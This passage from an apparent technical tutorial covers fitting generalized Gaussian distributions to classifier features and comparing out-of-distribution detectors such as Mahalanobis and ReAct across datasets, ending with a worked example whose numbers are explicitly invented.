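Here $\alpha$ sets the width and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The exponent $\beta$ is 2 for a Gaussian and 1 for a Laplacian. The tails are heavier than a Gaussian's when $\beta$ is below 2 and lighter when it is above 2 (*Generalized Gaussian Model for Learned Image Compression*, 2024).

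The deviation ratio gives a first estimate of the exponent. *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients* (2020) writes the density in terms of its standard deviation, and from that form one can derive

$$r=\frac{\Gamma(2/\beta)}{\sqrt{\Gamma(1/\beta)\,\Gamma(3/\beta)}}.$$

An exponent of 1.5 gives a ratio of 0.767, for example.

*Data-driven model construction for anisotropic dynamics of active matter* (2023), which fits the same density to errors in predicted velocities, warns that the exponent is notoriously difficult to estimate. A simple grid search is safer than adjusting everything at once. Try exponents from 0.5 to 4 in steps of 0.1. For each one, the best width is

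$$\alpha=\left(\beta\,\overline{|z-\mu|^\beta}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

You can choose the generalized Gaussian exponent with the highest likelihood on the fitting half, then compare that fit with the Gaussian and the Laplacian on held-out data. The comparison needs held-out data because the generalized Gaussian includes both of the others, so if you optimize all its parameters, its likelihood on the fitting half will be at least as high as theirs.

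If the ID exponent is close to 1, shaping rules derived for Gaussian ID features may not suit your model. An exponent of 1.5 means that neither the Gaussian nor the Laplacian is right. The fitted density is symmetric, so it will fit a strongly skewed unit poorly.

### Treat zeros separately

If a ReLU unit outputs many zeros, subtracting class means turns the single spike at zero into one spike per class. You can avoid this by counting the zeros first, then fitting curves to the raw positive values within each class. You can use training images for the fits if you have too few others. Means, covariances and norms should still include the zeros, because the detector uses the zeros too.

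If a share $q$ of the values is zero, each zero contributes $\log q$ to the log-likelihood and each positive value contributes $\log(1-q)+\log f(z)$, where $f$ is the curve for positive values. The terms in $q$ are the same for both curves, so only the positive values affect the comparison.

Each curve must integrate to one over the positive numbers, and you can ensure this by dividing each density by its mass above zero. If a Gaussian and a Laplacian both have mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.4, skipping this correction lowers the Gaussian's log-likelihood by 0.17 per value and the Laplacian's by 0.13. The difference of 0.04 is almost as large as the advantage a Gaussian fit has over a Laplacian fit when the data are Gaussian.

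*Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) covers truncated generalized Gaussians, which drop the negative part, and rectified ones, which move its mass to zero. The parameters of a rectified curve therefore also set the share of zeros. This is a poor assumption for a ResNet-50 because averaging over positions removes most zeros, so you can estimate the share separately instead. If a unit is zero in nearly every image of a class, it is better to report that share than to call the unit Gaussian or Laplacian.

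### Test detection on several kinds of OOD data

These checks describe ID features, but detection depends on how much ID and OOD features overlap. Müller and Hein's FPR95s for SwinV2-B show how much the best detector can vary between datasets.

| OOD dataset | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | ReAct | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 58.2% | 31.3% | 35.1% | 57.2% |
| SSB-hard | 81.4% | 62.0% | 48.8% | 82.3% |
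| Textures | 41.5% | 28.7% | 44.8% | 35.4% |
| OpenImage-O | 23.2% | 9.7% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| iNaturalist | 3.5% | 1.6% | 7.2% | 6.8% |

Mahalanobis++ wins on four datasets, including NINCO, but loses to ReAct by 13 points on SSB-hard. NINCO and SSB-hard are both near-OOD, so testing on one dataset of each type is not enough.

Mondal and colleagues found a similar reversal between two sets of generated images. On images from Stable Diffusion, ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input, had a higher AUROC than their piecewise linear function (78.6% against 72.0%). On images from BigGAN, an older generator, their function had the higher AUROC (54.0% against 44.3%).

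The shape of the OOD features can also change. When Mondal and colleagues added more noise to the same ImageNet photographs, the best shaping function became more strongly regularized. Müller and Hein found that feature norms also depend on the kind of OOD image. It is safer to measure each OOD dataset separately, because pooling them can create a heavy tail that none of them has. Even then, a Laplacian fit on one dataset is weak evidence that the features of another are Laplacian.

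It also helps to look through the test images. Müller and Hein note that most OOD datasets in OpenOOD contain some images of known classes. NINCO is an exception, because such images were removed from it. If a tenth of the "OOD" images are really ID and the detector accepts 95% of those, FPR95 can't fall below 9.5%. Shaping rules also need OOD images for tuning, and these should come from a different source than the test images.

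### An invented example

Suppose a wildlife group has a camera-trap classifier for 100 species. It has 512 features, which can be negative, and was trained on 600 images per class. All class means have about the same length. Every number in this example is invented.

| Check | Expected for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in norm within a typical class (standard deviation / average) | 2.7% | 8% |
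| Variation in norm over all classes | 2.7% | 13% |
| 99.9th percentile in a random direction | 3.09 | 3.6 |
| The same, using each class's own standard deviation | 3.09 | 3.3 |
| Deviation score for class variances | 0.003 | 0.16 |
| Kurtosis of a typical unit | 3 | 3.8 |
| Deviation ratio of a typical unit | 0.798 | 0.774 |

The norms vary too much, and the heavy tail appears even along a random direction, so the units probably share a scale. Using each class's own standard deviation removes more than half of the excess at the 99.9th percentile, so differences in scale between classes cause most of the tail. Differences between images probably cause the rest.

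With each unit scaled to variance 1, the average held-out log-likelihood is −1.419 for the Gaussian, −1.437 for the Laplacian, and −1.412 for a generalized Gaussian with a fitted exponent of 1.6. The Gaussian's is 0.018 higher than the Laplacian's, so these results don't support a Laplacian model of the ID features. The generalized Gaussian improves on the Gaussian by only 0.007.

The group then normalizes the features and repeats the checks. The deviation score falls to 0.04 and the kurtosis to 3.2, which makes normalized Mahalanobis the leading candidate. A shaping rule could still do better, because its performance also depends on the OOD images. The group therefore tests four detectors, tuning ReAct on noise images that it leaves out of the test. The table shows the FPR95 of each.

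| OOD images | Mahalanobis | Normalized Mahalanobis | ReAct | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar species | 58% | 45% | 52% | 55% |
| People and vehicles | 24% | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| Empty scenes | 38% | 31% | 22% | 33% |
| Black or blurred frames | 60% | 4% | 35% | 2% |
| Average | 45% | 24% | 34% | 27% |

The group mainly wants to catch unfamiliar species, so it chooses normalized Mahalanobis, which also has the best average. The choice would change if most OOD pictures were empty scenes. With 70% empty scenes, 15% people and vehicles, 10% unfamiliar species and 5% faulty frames, ReAct would accept 26% of OOD pictures and normalized Mahalanobis would accept 29%.
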